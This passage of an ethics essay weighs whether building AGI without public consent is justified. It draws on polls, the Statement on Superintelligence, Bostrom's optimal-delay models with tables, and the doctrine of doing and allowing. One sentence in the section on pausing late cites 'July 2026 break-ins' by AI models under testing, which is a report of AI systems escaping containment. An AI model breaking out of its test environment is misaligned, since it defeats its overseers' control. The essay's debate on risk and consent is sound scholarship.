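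Officials who leave AI companies alone because they dismiss extinction forecasts haven't accepted a 10% risk of extinction, just as a patient who agrees to an operation because she thinks it is harmless hasn't accepted a one-in-ten chance of death. The Blaze's opinion column *‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop!" This is hard to read as permission to endanger everyone. If anything, Vance leaves the companies to judge whether they are building something dangerous, and some of their own staff think they might be.

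Elections are also an imprecise measure of public opinion on AI. Voters in 2024 had one vote to cover prices, immigration and every other issue, and a promise about an executive order in a party platform isn't the same as a campaign about extinction. The Los Angeles Times article reports that few Americans think either party handles AI better than the other, and that 67% disapprove of Trump's performance on it. So even if his election gave him the authority to decide AI policy, it doesn't show that the public agrees with his decisions.

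Samuel accepts that a few individuals decided to build many earlier technologies. But she argues that the printing press and the telegraph couldn't have wiped out humanity, and that governments set up international oversight of technologies that might, such as nuclear and biological weapons. She also rejects the claim that nobody can hold technology back. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in the 1970s, and people still don't clone humans.

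Her precedents support her argument a little less well than she suggests. The nuclear treaty she cites came more than 20 years after the first bombs. The Manhattan Project had a president's approval but was secret, so the public had no say in the Trinity test. Trinity is therefore a poor model of consent, though its physicists had more public authority than the company in case A.

### Can one country accept a risk for the others?

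In 1978 Austrians voted, by about 50.5% to 49.5%, not to open a nuclear plant already built at Zwentendorf, and it never produced power. The vote was about as explicit as a collective refusal can be, and with about 30,000 more yes votes it would have been an equally explicit authorisation. But Austria's neighbours had no vote, though an accident could have affected them. The Czechs later opened a plant at Temelín, near the Austrian border, over Austrian protests.

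The problem is far bigger for AGI. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 American presidential election, fewer than 2% of the people alive. Even if all of them had studied the risk and voted to accept it, the farmer who has never used a computer would still have had no say unless he was American. Americans also could not accept the risk only for themselves, since an AI that killed everyone in the United States would presumably kill everyone in other countries too.

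Countries endanger foreigners all the time without their consent, by burning coal for example. A defender of AGI development can cite this precedent, but it is evidence only of what governments get away with. Other governments could authorise the risk by signing a treaty that allowed development on certain terms. Such a treaty would represent citizens of democracies much better than it would represent people under dictators, who never chose the person signing for them. Children would depend on adults to decide for them, as they do in every election.

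Many people seem to want the risks of advanced AI managed internationally. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI researchers for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). More than half of each group wanted treaties, intergovernmental bodies and non-governmental organisations to manage these risks. Only about 26% of the voters and 15% of the researchers chose technology companies.

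### What people tell pollsters

The most detailed poll on superintelligence, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), surveyed 2,000 American adults and has a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" would far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

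The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published the poll. In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the main finding is that 64% oppose developing superhuman AI at least until it is proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks this down into 30% who say never and 34% who would accept it once somebody confirms that it is safe. (The Institute also gives money to Transformer's publisher.)

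Three more recent surveys were reported in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times article covers the first, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and Labow (2026) presents the same survey for the pollsters in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the second. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers the third, by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm.

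| Poll | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should companies develop superhuman AI, if at all? | 30% never; 34% only once confirmed safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Do you support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | 68% support; 25% oppose |
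| CBS News, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Americans want to slow it but not stop it |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |

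These figures don't support everything that campaigners have claimed. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, but the other 95% included people who were unsure or happy with normal business practice. Torres writes in the Truthdig essay that a public vote would probably end the enterprise. It might, but that prediction doesn't fit well with the CBS News poll, and only 30% of Bryson Gillette's respondents ruled out superhuman AI for good.

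Many Americans also see benefits in advanced AI. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, and 58% thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Some answers conflict. While 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, regulating AI "like software" was also among the three most popular approaches, and governments hardly check most software before its release.

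Wording probably explains some of the differences between polls. Someone who wants AI to slow down might well support a temporary pause if a pollster describes a bill containing one. The Data for Progress question combined that pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so 68% support for the combination doesn't show that voters want both equally. None of the polls here found a majority in favour of continuing at the present pace.

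Even if a later poll found that 70% of Americans supported building superintelligence immediately, the builders wouldn't have consent. Consent requires an act, not just a favourable attitude. A neighbour who would happily lend you her ladder hasn't given you permission to take it until she says yes. People answering a pollster don't think they are giving a company permission to do anything, and 2,000 respondents can't give permission on behalf of everyone else.

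Polls are better at undermining claims of consent than at establishing them. If a builder says that the public has tacitly agreed, the 64% of respondents who think AI is developing too fast count against that claim. Polls are also the most direct evidence available, at least about Americans, of whether people would agree if asked. And people can go along with something they never accepted. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he couldn't do anything to control AI, which sounds more like resignation than permission.

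### Asking the public directly

The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right.

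Under the Statement, the prohibition would stay in place until the public wanted it lifted, even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, leaves out this condition when he says the Statement simply asks for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The condition makes sense if people are entitled to refuse a transformation of their lives as well as a risk of death. It also avoids Hansson's problem, since it requires "buy-in" from the public as a whole and gives no individual a veto.

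But the Statement doesn't say which public has to agree, or how to tell whether it has. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Institute, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their work was acceptable, and that "we did". The Institute had polled only 2,000 Americans. The signatories can't speak for humanity either, since only about one in 160,000 people worldwide has signed.

Samuel considers the objection that the public knows too little to tell inventors what to do. She answers that people can decide whether some kinds of AI should exist without settling the details of AI policy. She quotes Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, who thinks voters are the right people to ask about the direction society should take.

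The objection has some force when the question is factual. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a standard defence of democracy, if 10,001 voters each have an independent 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 49% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. A vote on how likely AI is to kill everyone could therefore go badly wrong. But how much risk to accept isn't a factual question, and a patient doesn't lose her right to refuse surgery because her doctor knows more about it.

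It also isn't clear that ignorance turns people against AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can currently do. Of those with high scores, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But people who work in AI, who may understand the technology better but also earn their living from it, were much keener, and 52% supported unrestricted development.

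A citizens' assembly would give better evidence than a poll because its members, ordinary people chosen at random, hear from experts and discuss the question before they vote. Ireland held one on abortion before the whole electorate decided the question in a 2018 referendum. No country appears to have held a referendum on building AGI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, but the exercise did not cover whether the company should build the chatbot's successors.

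According to Truthdig, Altman said in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved in the project, he would want to know why its builders got to decide what happened to him. Torres points out that OpenAI never held the elections.

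## Counting what a halt or delay would impose, and on whom

Nobody has asked the public whether to build AGI, or people with incurable diseases whether they would wait five more years for a cure. A halt, meaning a legally enforced stop to developing more capable AI, would affect these patients whether or not they agreed to it. This is premise 4 of the parity argument, and case B is its fairest test.

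The heaviest cost would fall on people who died during the halt of something AGI would have cured. People in poor countries would also lose if AGI would have made them richer. Suppose it would have raised a country's growth from 4% to 10% a year. Someone there living on $1,000 a year would have had about $1,610 after five years, but under the treaty she has about $1,220. (The real gap would probably be smaller, because the treaty stops companies from developing new models but lets people go on using the old ones.)

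Everyone would also go without AGI's help against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and AGI would have removed it, a five-year halt would mean another 40 million expected deaths. Governments would have to enforce the treaty too, for example by inspecting data centres and tracking advanced chips. Hardly anyone can afford to train a leading AI model, so at first the ban itself would restrict few people. But if training became cheap enough to do at home, inspectors would need to watch far more people.

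### Surgery instead of roulette

The working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, February 2026) gives the most detailed argument against a long wait. It replies partly to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will be dead within a few decades.

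He therefore rejects the Russian roulette analogy and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once. Without it, the patient has a small chance of dying each day and will eventually die. It may be sensible to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. He leaves future generations for later work, along with what he calls "arcane" matters such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. These are large omissions, and he says that anyone deciding what is best overall would have to consider more than his models include.

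In the simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure is how many more years someone would live on average if they always had the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it now gives people more years on average than never launching it when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

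The threshold falls to 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, bringing it to 60 years. It rises to 67% if those 60 years would also be twice as good.

### Forty years or a thousand

Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live and would have 1,000 if AGI succeeded. Building AGI would increase her expected remaining years as long as its risk of killing her was below 96% (1 − 40/1,000). The threshold is this high because the promised life is so long.

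Now suppose she thinks a successful AGI has only a 10% chance of giving her the 1,000 years, and that otherwise she would still have 40. She can then expect 136 years if it succeeds (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 40), and the threshold is 71%. She may also care less about distant years. If she discounts future years at 3% a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's models, 40 years are worth about 23 to her today and 1,000 years only about 33.

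| Chance that a successful AGI gives her 1,000 years | Highest acceptable risk, if all years count equally | Highest acceptable risk, with a 3% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 30% |
| 10% | 71% | 4% |
| 1% | 19% | 0.4% |

A person who makes both adjustments and thinks she has a 10% chance of getting the 1,000 years should refuse the 10% risk at which case A ends. Someone who expects AGI to make life much better as well as longer should be more willing to accept that risk. If every year after AGI were twice as good, all six thresholds would be at least 50%.

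But few people would risk a 50% chance of death to have twice as good a life. Bostrom himself notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He allows for this in a later model by making each extra year worth less than the one before.

### How long to wait

The thresholds above compare launching AGI now with never launching it. Supporters of a temporary halt want a third option, which is to launch it later, when it is safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

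*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p* is the risk of extinction if AGI is launched today, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before AGI (1 in 40) and *m*₁ afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety research adds more to people's life expectancy than another year of ordinary deaths takes away.

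*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for a wide range of assumptions, including these:

| Yearly cut in risk from safety research | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
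| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and research reduces it steadily but slowly. If research reduces the risk very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it doesn't reduce the risk at all, there is no reason to wait for more research.

Other assumptions change the answer considerably. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months in the basic model and 2.6 years with a 3% discount rate. If life after AGI is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. Adding a typical degree of caution about gambling with one's life makes the best delay about a year.

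One of Bostrom's inputs greatly exaggerates the harm of short delays. He uses an annual death rate of 1 in 40, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but 170,000 deaths a day come to only about 62 million a year. Although his rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, it assumes the same risk of death every year. Most people with 40 years left are very unlikely to die in the next five.

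The difference is enough to reverse his formula's verdict on case B. Suppose companies could launch AGI today with a 10% risk of extinction, and research would bring the risk down to 4% in five years. With Bostrom's death rate, the best delay is zero. With the actual death rate, it is about five and a half years, slightly longer than the treaty lasts. (The correction would work the other way for a very long delay, because today's children would be old by then and dying at a higher rate than 1 in 40.)

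### Pausing late

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers will be able to study the real system and use it in their work. He therefore recommends building AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth").

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk today is 20%. Research cuts the risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives. It then cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, before progress slows again. The best pause starts when AGI is ready and lasts about nine months. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would do best to build it at once and pause for 1.3 years, launching it 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would.

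This advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which nobody has observed yet. It also assumes that companies can keep AGI safely contained while they study it, because Bostrom's models put all of its extinction risk at the moment of launch. The July 2026 break-ins by models being tested are a good reason to doubt that assumption. If AGI is dangerous before launch, hurrying to build it and then pausing is less safe than his figures suggest.

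One option is for only the leading company to pause, using up its lead on extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement powers and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But the lead may be too short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works through a scenario in which a developer would need 35.5 months of safety learning to keep the danger below a set limit, while its lead allows only 12. Bostrom says the leading companies are currently only a few months apart.

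A treaty could last longer, but Bostrom worries that it would drive research into secret programmes, lead to a more authoritarian world or turn into a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving in the meantime, so AI could advance dangerously fast once the halt ended. He is more open to a short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

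### Future people and economic growth

Counting future people makes delay look far easier to justify. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how many people could live around other stars if humanity settled them. Even on its cautious figures, every second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom still argued against hurrying, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses them all. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, the six points in case B would justify waiting 60 million years.

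The 2003 paper also says that people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway should balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. The 2026 models are an attempt to strike that balance, so the two papers are consistent. Their answers differ so much because they count different people.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept an even higher risk. If that is right, the people who decide when to launch AGI may be willing to take a bigger risk than is good for humanity.

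Economic growth alone is usually a weaker reason to gamble than longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes people 10% richer each year they use it but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. With these illustrative figures, people should stop using it once a year of life is worth more than ten times what they consume in a year (10% ÷ 1%). For the average American, a year of life is already worth about six times annual consumption, roughly $250,000 against $40,000, and the ratio rises as people get richer.

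How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under another common assumption, that extra money loses value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have accepted a 4% risk. If the AI carries a 2% risk each year rather than 1%, they shouldn't use it at all under either assumption.

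Jones finds that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer, since the gain and the loss are then both measured in lives. He also finds that poor people would be willing to accept more risk, because they benefit more from extra money. This supports the complaint that a halt would be especially hard on poor countries, but only if AGI's benefits would reach them.

Results like these are fragile. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to decisions about pausing, but later found an error in the code. The corrected version showed that some pause was best in cases where the original had not.

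### Lives lost and saved in case B

About 62 million people die each year. Suppose AGI would prevent a fifth of those deaths. The five-year treaty would then leave about 62 million deaths unprevented but save 480 million lives in expectation, or nearly eight for each one lost. By this count, the treaty would be worthwhile unless it cut the risk by less than about 0.8 percentage points.

A fifth is only a guess. Bostrom points out that new medical treatments must go through trials and then reach people around the world, so even very good ones might take years to save many lives. But if AGI could somehow prevent every death from its first day, 310 million people would die because of the halt. The halt would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than 3.9 percentage points.

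The chance of living for 1,000 years doesn't change this comparison much, because people who die during the halt lose that chance, but so does everyone killed by an unsafe AGI. A benefit that large is a strong reason both to want AGI eventually and to make sure people survive its arrival.

Case B assumes that the treaty works. If a failed treaty left the risk at 10% but still delayed the benefits by five years, the treaty would need only a 13% chance of working to be worthwhile. If failure drove research into secret military programmes and raised the risk to 12%, the treaty would need a 35% chance, or 73% if AGI could have prevented every death during the halt. So Bostrom's list of ways a halt could backfire is a much better objection to case B than the deaths during the halt, unless AGI would prevent far more than a fifth of them.

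The treaty also has to end. If AGI would save a fifth of the people who die each year, a halt that reduced the risk by six percentage points would have lost more lives than it saved after about 39 years. If AGI would save all of them, the halt would reach that point after about eight years.

These totals differ in how certain the losses are. If AGI would have worked, the 62 million deaths are close to certain. The treaty has a 6% chance of saving everybody from extinction and a 94% chance of saving nobody from it. Someone who gives greater weight to deaths that are sure to happen, as ex post contractualists do, might therefore reject the treaty even though it saves more people on average.

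### Old and young

The treaty also affects people of different ages very differently. It raises each person's chance of surviving the arrival of AGI from 90% to 96%, but only if they live through the five-year halt. A person is better off without the treaty if their chance of dying during the halt from something AGI would have cured is more than about 6%.

A healthy child is far below 6%, and a patient with advanced cancer is far above it. If AGI could prevent every death, people in rich countries would typically pass 6% in their sixties. If it could prevent only a fifth of deaths at each age, they would pass it at around 80. A single treaty can't suit all these people, so it would certainly leave some of them worse off, and premise 4 is true.

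Bostrom says people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore be a reason to launch sooner. A critic could reply that people over 70 have already had a full life, while the young stand to lose most of theirs. Bostrom thinks this underestimates how much old people value living. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

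That is good evidence that old people value their own lives, but not that they would gamble with their grandchildren's lives. Bostrom accepts that some wouldn't. He adds that many young people would accept more risk for their parents' sake, so the two effects might roughly cancel.

### The patient's consent

A surgeon needs the patient's permission, however good the odds. One commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objects that Bostrom's surgery analogy ignores the patient's wishes and leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks the builders of superintelligence should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's people.

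Bostrom's defenders can fairly reply that a halt also overrides the patients who want the operation. This reply restates premise 4. A surgeon doesn't operate without the patient's permission, but whether the same default should apply to AGI depends partly on whether withholding a benefit is a harm.

The two sides also disagree about what people would choose. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström thinks most people would find the offer absurd even at a 1% risk. In the Bryson Gillette poll, majorities supported the goal of ending disease and death but opposed building superhuman AI before it is proven safe. This suggests that people want the benefits but would rather wait for them, though the pollsters didn't ask what odds they would accept.

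Decker also argues that extinction only rearranges deaths that were going to happen anyway. But the same is true of murder, since every victim would have died eventually. Many people want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue, and Bostrom's models leave out the second wish.

He replied in the comments that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, and that it is worth working out what each plausible view implies. He also said that governments in practice spend far more on living citizens than on future generations. Both replies are reasonable, but they support only a modest conclusion, because the right delay could be much longer than his tables suggest if other views also count.

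In the models, death is also the worst outcome. Another commenter fears that a few powerful people might use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. Someone who thinks that would be worse than dying should accept less risk than Bostrom's thresholds allow, even if she is sure that AGI would obey its owners.

### What can be undone

Governments can end a mistaken halt, but nobody can reverse extinction. This makes waiting more attractive when people expect to learn something useful from it. In one of Bostrom's models, researchers don't know how dangerous AGI is but can test it repeatedly, launching early if it passes and waiting if it fails. In one scenario, the tests raise the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

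Ending a halt would not bring back the people who died during it. Bostrom also doubts that governments would always end a halt when they should. Each time a launch date approached, leaders might decide to wait a little longer, especially if they were healthy enough to expect to survive the delay. A treaty that expired unless governments voted to renew it would reduce this danger, but it would also make it easier for an impatient government to restart the race.

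### Cures without AGI

Some of the benefits may not require AGI. The treaty could allow companies to build specialised AI to design drugs or study ageing. If such systems prevented half the deaths that AGI would have prevented, the number of lives lost to the halt in case B would fall from 62 million to 31 million.

One reader complains that Bostrom treats medical progress without AGI as a side issue, when it is the most obvious alternative. Such progress does matter in his models. He says that if people became confident that deaths from age-related decline would soon fall by 90%, it might be reasonable to wait 50 years for AGI. In the comments, he agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but noted that progress has been slow. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, and sees this as another reason to pause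 as late as possible.

That is a good argument against stopping all AI research today, but a weaker one against a treaty that stops only the most capable general systems. Deciding which systems to exempt would be difficult, because an AI good enough at biology to cure new diseases might also help someone create them.

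## Asking whether causing a risk is worse than failing to prevent one

People killed by the company's model in case A would die because of something the company built, while patients who died waiting for a cure under the treaty in case B would die of diseases that no government gave them. Many people think this difference matters. Their view, which philosophers call the doctrine of doing and allowing, is that causing a harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent an equal one. If they are right, counting expected deaths isn't enough to compare the builders with those who would stop them.

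### Killing and letting die

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) compares two decisions. The driver of a runaway tram will kill five men if he stays on his track, or one man if he steers onto another. A judge can save five hostages from rioters only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both must choose between one death and five, but most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and the judge should not frame the innocent man.

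Foot explains this by distinguishing negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them. The driver will break a negative duty whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would have to break a negative duty to fulfil a positive one, and negative duties are usually stricter. Similarly, doctors may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of it and let a sixth who needs all of it die, but they may not kill someone to make a life-saving serum from his body.

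Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who must either kill one person or let five die. Many people still think he may turn the tram, which is a problem for Foot's view, though Thomson eventually decided that he may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a version by Frances Kamm with five people on each track. If killing were no worse than letting die, the bystander could toss a coin to decide, but clearly he should not turn the tram.

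Warren Quinn defends stricter negative duties by arguing that if others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would really belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this shows only that people need some protected rights, and doesn't explain why those should be rights against harm. Fiona Woollard tries to explain why. If you injure me, you intrude on what is mine, but if I must always rescue you, your needs intrude on my body and belongings. For my body and belongings to be truly mine, I need protection from harm and some freedom not to help. Her account supports the farmer's complaint in case A, since the company endangers his body for its own project. It also gives the company's staff some protection against people who want to take over their work for a good cause.

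James Rachels uses two cases to argue that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Smith is no worse than Jones. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he takes the same view of people who could give money for famine relief and don't. If he is right, politicians who could easily end a 10% risk of extinction and choose not to may be as guilty as the people creating it.

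Shelly Kagan, another critic of the distinction, doubts that one pair of cases can settle the matter, because a factor might matter in some contexts and not others. Quinn's better reply is that the doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified act is. The police can enter your home for reasons that wouldn't justify a neighbour doing so, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as a neighbour's break-in. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so they can be equally wicked even if killing usually needs a stronger justification than letting someone die.

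Jonathan Bennett thinks you do a harm if most of the other ways you could have moved would have avoided it, and allow it if most of them wouldn't have. Pouring salt on a slug is doing harm, because nearly anything else you might have done would have spared it. Leaving it in the path of a car is allowing harm, because nearly anything else you might have done would also have left it there. The number of alternative movements seems morally irrelevant, so Bennett concludes that doing harm isn't worse in itself than allowing it, and only seems worse because it's usually easier to avoid. Even on his view, a company that could simply decline to train a model is more blameworthy than a citizen who would have to struggle to stop it, but not more blameworthy than a president who could stop it with a signature.

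A company can't turn causing a harm into allowing it by pointing to a rival that was about to build an equally dangerous model. That defence relies on defining doing harm by whether the harm would have happened without the agent, as many philosophers have tried to do. Against this definition, Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. Franz has killed the prisoner, even though his colleague Hans would otherwise have done exactly the same.

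An AGI developer also can't easily blame the AI. Mogensen and MacAskill describe an arms trader who sells weapons to a murderous dictator, knowing that a competitor would otherwise make the sale. They argue that the trader is actively involved in the killings even though other people carry them out. Someone who builds a machine that later chooses to kill is, if anything, more closely connected to the deaths than the trader is.

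### Harm that nobody intends

The builders could say instead that they don't want anyone to die. Under the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of two bombers. One kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, and the other attacks a military target knowing that the bombs will kill the same number of civilians nearby. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first bombing but may permit the second.

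Besides having good intentions, the agent must expect a benefit large enough to justify the harm and must try to reduce that harm. Michael Walzer, a philosopher of war, adds that people who cause such harm must be willing to take extra risks themselves or give up some of the benefit to reduce it.

Foot mentions a real case in which merchants sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. She compares them with gravediggers who supply the same oil because they need customers. Only the gravediggers want people to die, but both groups are murderers. The company in case A is less culpable than the merchants, because it thinks its product will probably kill nobody. But not intending any deaths is no better an excuse for the company than it is for the merchants.

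Foot doubts that intention matters much in any of these cases. Suppose a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. Making the gas seems wrong even though his death would only be a side effect. On Foot's view, the firm in case C also can't justify its 3% risk of catastrophe by saying that it aims only to disable computers and that a catastrophe would be a side effect.

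### Who acts and who omits

| Party | What it does | Doing or allowing? | What the doctrine implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder in case A | Trains a dangerous model | Doing | It needs a strong justification for endangering people who threatened no one |
| A bystander who lets it build | Nothing | Allowing | Her failure is easier to justify, especially if stopping it would be hard |
| A legislature that passes no law | Nothing | Allowing | Its failure is easier to justify than building, but harder than the bystander's |
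| A legislature that imposes a halt | Forbids training and enforces the ban | Doing, at least to the builders | It needs a justification for interfering with them, and perhaps with patients |
| The firm in case C | Disables its rivals' computers | Doing | It needs a strong justification for the damage and for the new 3% risk |

Positive duties vary in strictness, and the legislature's duty to prevent harm is stricter than the bystander's. Foot contrasts feeding your own children with feeding children in distant countries, and a legislature's duty to protect its citizens is more like the first. A legislature may also do more than fail to prevent harm. If Congress overrode state laws that were holding dangerous models back, it would be removing a barrier, which is an act even if the companies then caused the harm.

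Someone who accepts the doctrine should therefore judge the builders more harshly than the people who tolerate them, but should also be wary of forcible intervention. Foot thinks our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to stop others from injuring them, and the firm in case C would break the stricter duty to fulfil the weaker one. Perhaps its rivals can't complain much about their computers, since they have endangered the public, but the firm would also expose the farmer, who has endangered nobody, to a new 3% risk.

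The firm might answer that it has a special duty to act because it helped create the danger. Nathan Hanna has written about people who can still prevent their own past acts from killing someone. Suppose a woman poisoned a teapot this morning and her victim will drink from it this afternoon. She must warn him, even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. But if an unconscious man is blocking the only road to the victim's house, she may not drive over him, even if five people are about to drink the tea. By the same reasoning, the firm has an unusually strong duty to undo the danger it helped create, beginning with its own models, but that duty doesn't allow it to endanger the farmer.

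### Is a halt like blocking a rescue?

Patients who would have benefited from AGI might say that halting its development harms them too. Whether they are right depends partly on who would have provided the help.

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, discusses cases in which someone removes a protection. In one, your accountant misunderstands you and is about to give a tenth of your income to save people in a poor village, so you phone to stop him. In another, a man jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put up, and his enemy pulls the net away. You only let the villagers die, but the enemy kills the man who jumped. Under McMahan's test, removing a protection counts as allowing harm only if you provided the protection yourself and it either needs more from you or isn't yet working.

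A company that chooses to stop building AGI passes this test, as does a government that stops funding an AI project, because each merely withholds its own help. A government that bans privately funded research fails it, because the help would have come from somebody else. The patients therefore have a more serious complaint against such a ban than against a refused grant.

Other philosophers treat such cases as a separate category. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Hanser thinks that preventing a rescue is normally no worse than letting someone die, but is worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the person who interferes. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think that removing a barrier to harm falls between doing harm and allowing it, and that people should make greater sacrifices to avoid removing one than to avoid merely allowing harm. On either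 view, a ban on private research needs more justification than a refusal to fund it.

But the patients' claim is weaker than the claim of the man above the net. The net was already there, whereas nobody has built AGI or knows whether it would cure them. The company owns its computers and could close tomorrow without violating anybody's right to be cured. A halt interferes with the company's property and its researchers' work, and the patients lose the chance that those researchers would have chosen to help them. The patients would have a stronger complaint if the treaty shut down existing models that doctors were using to treat them, but case B stops only new development.

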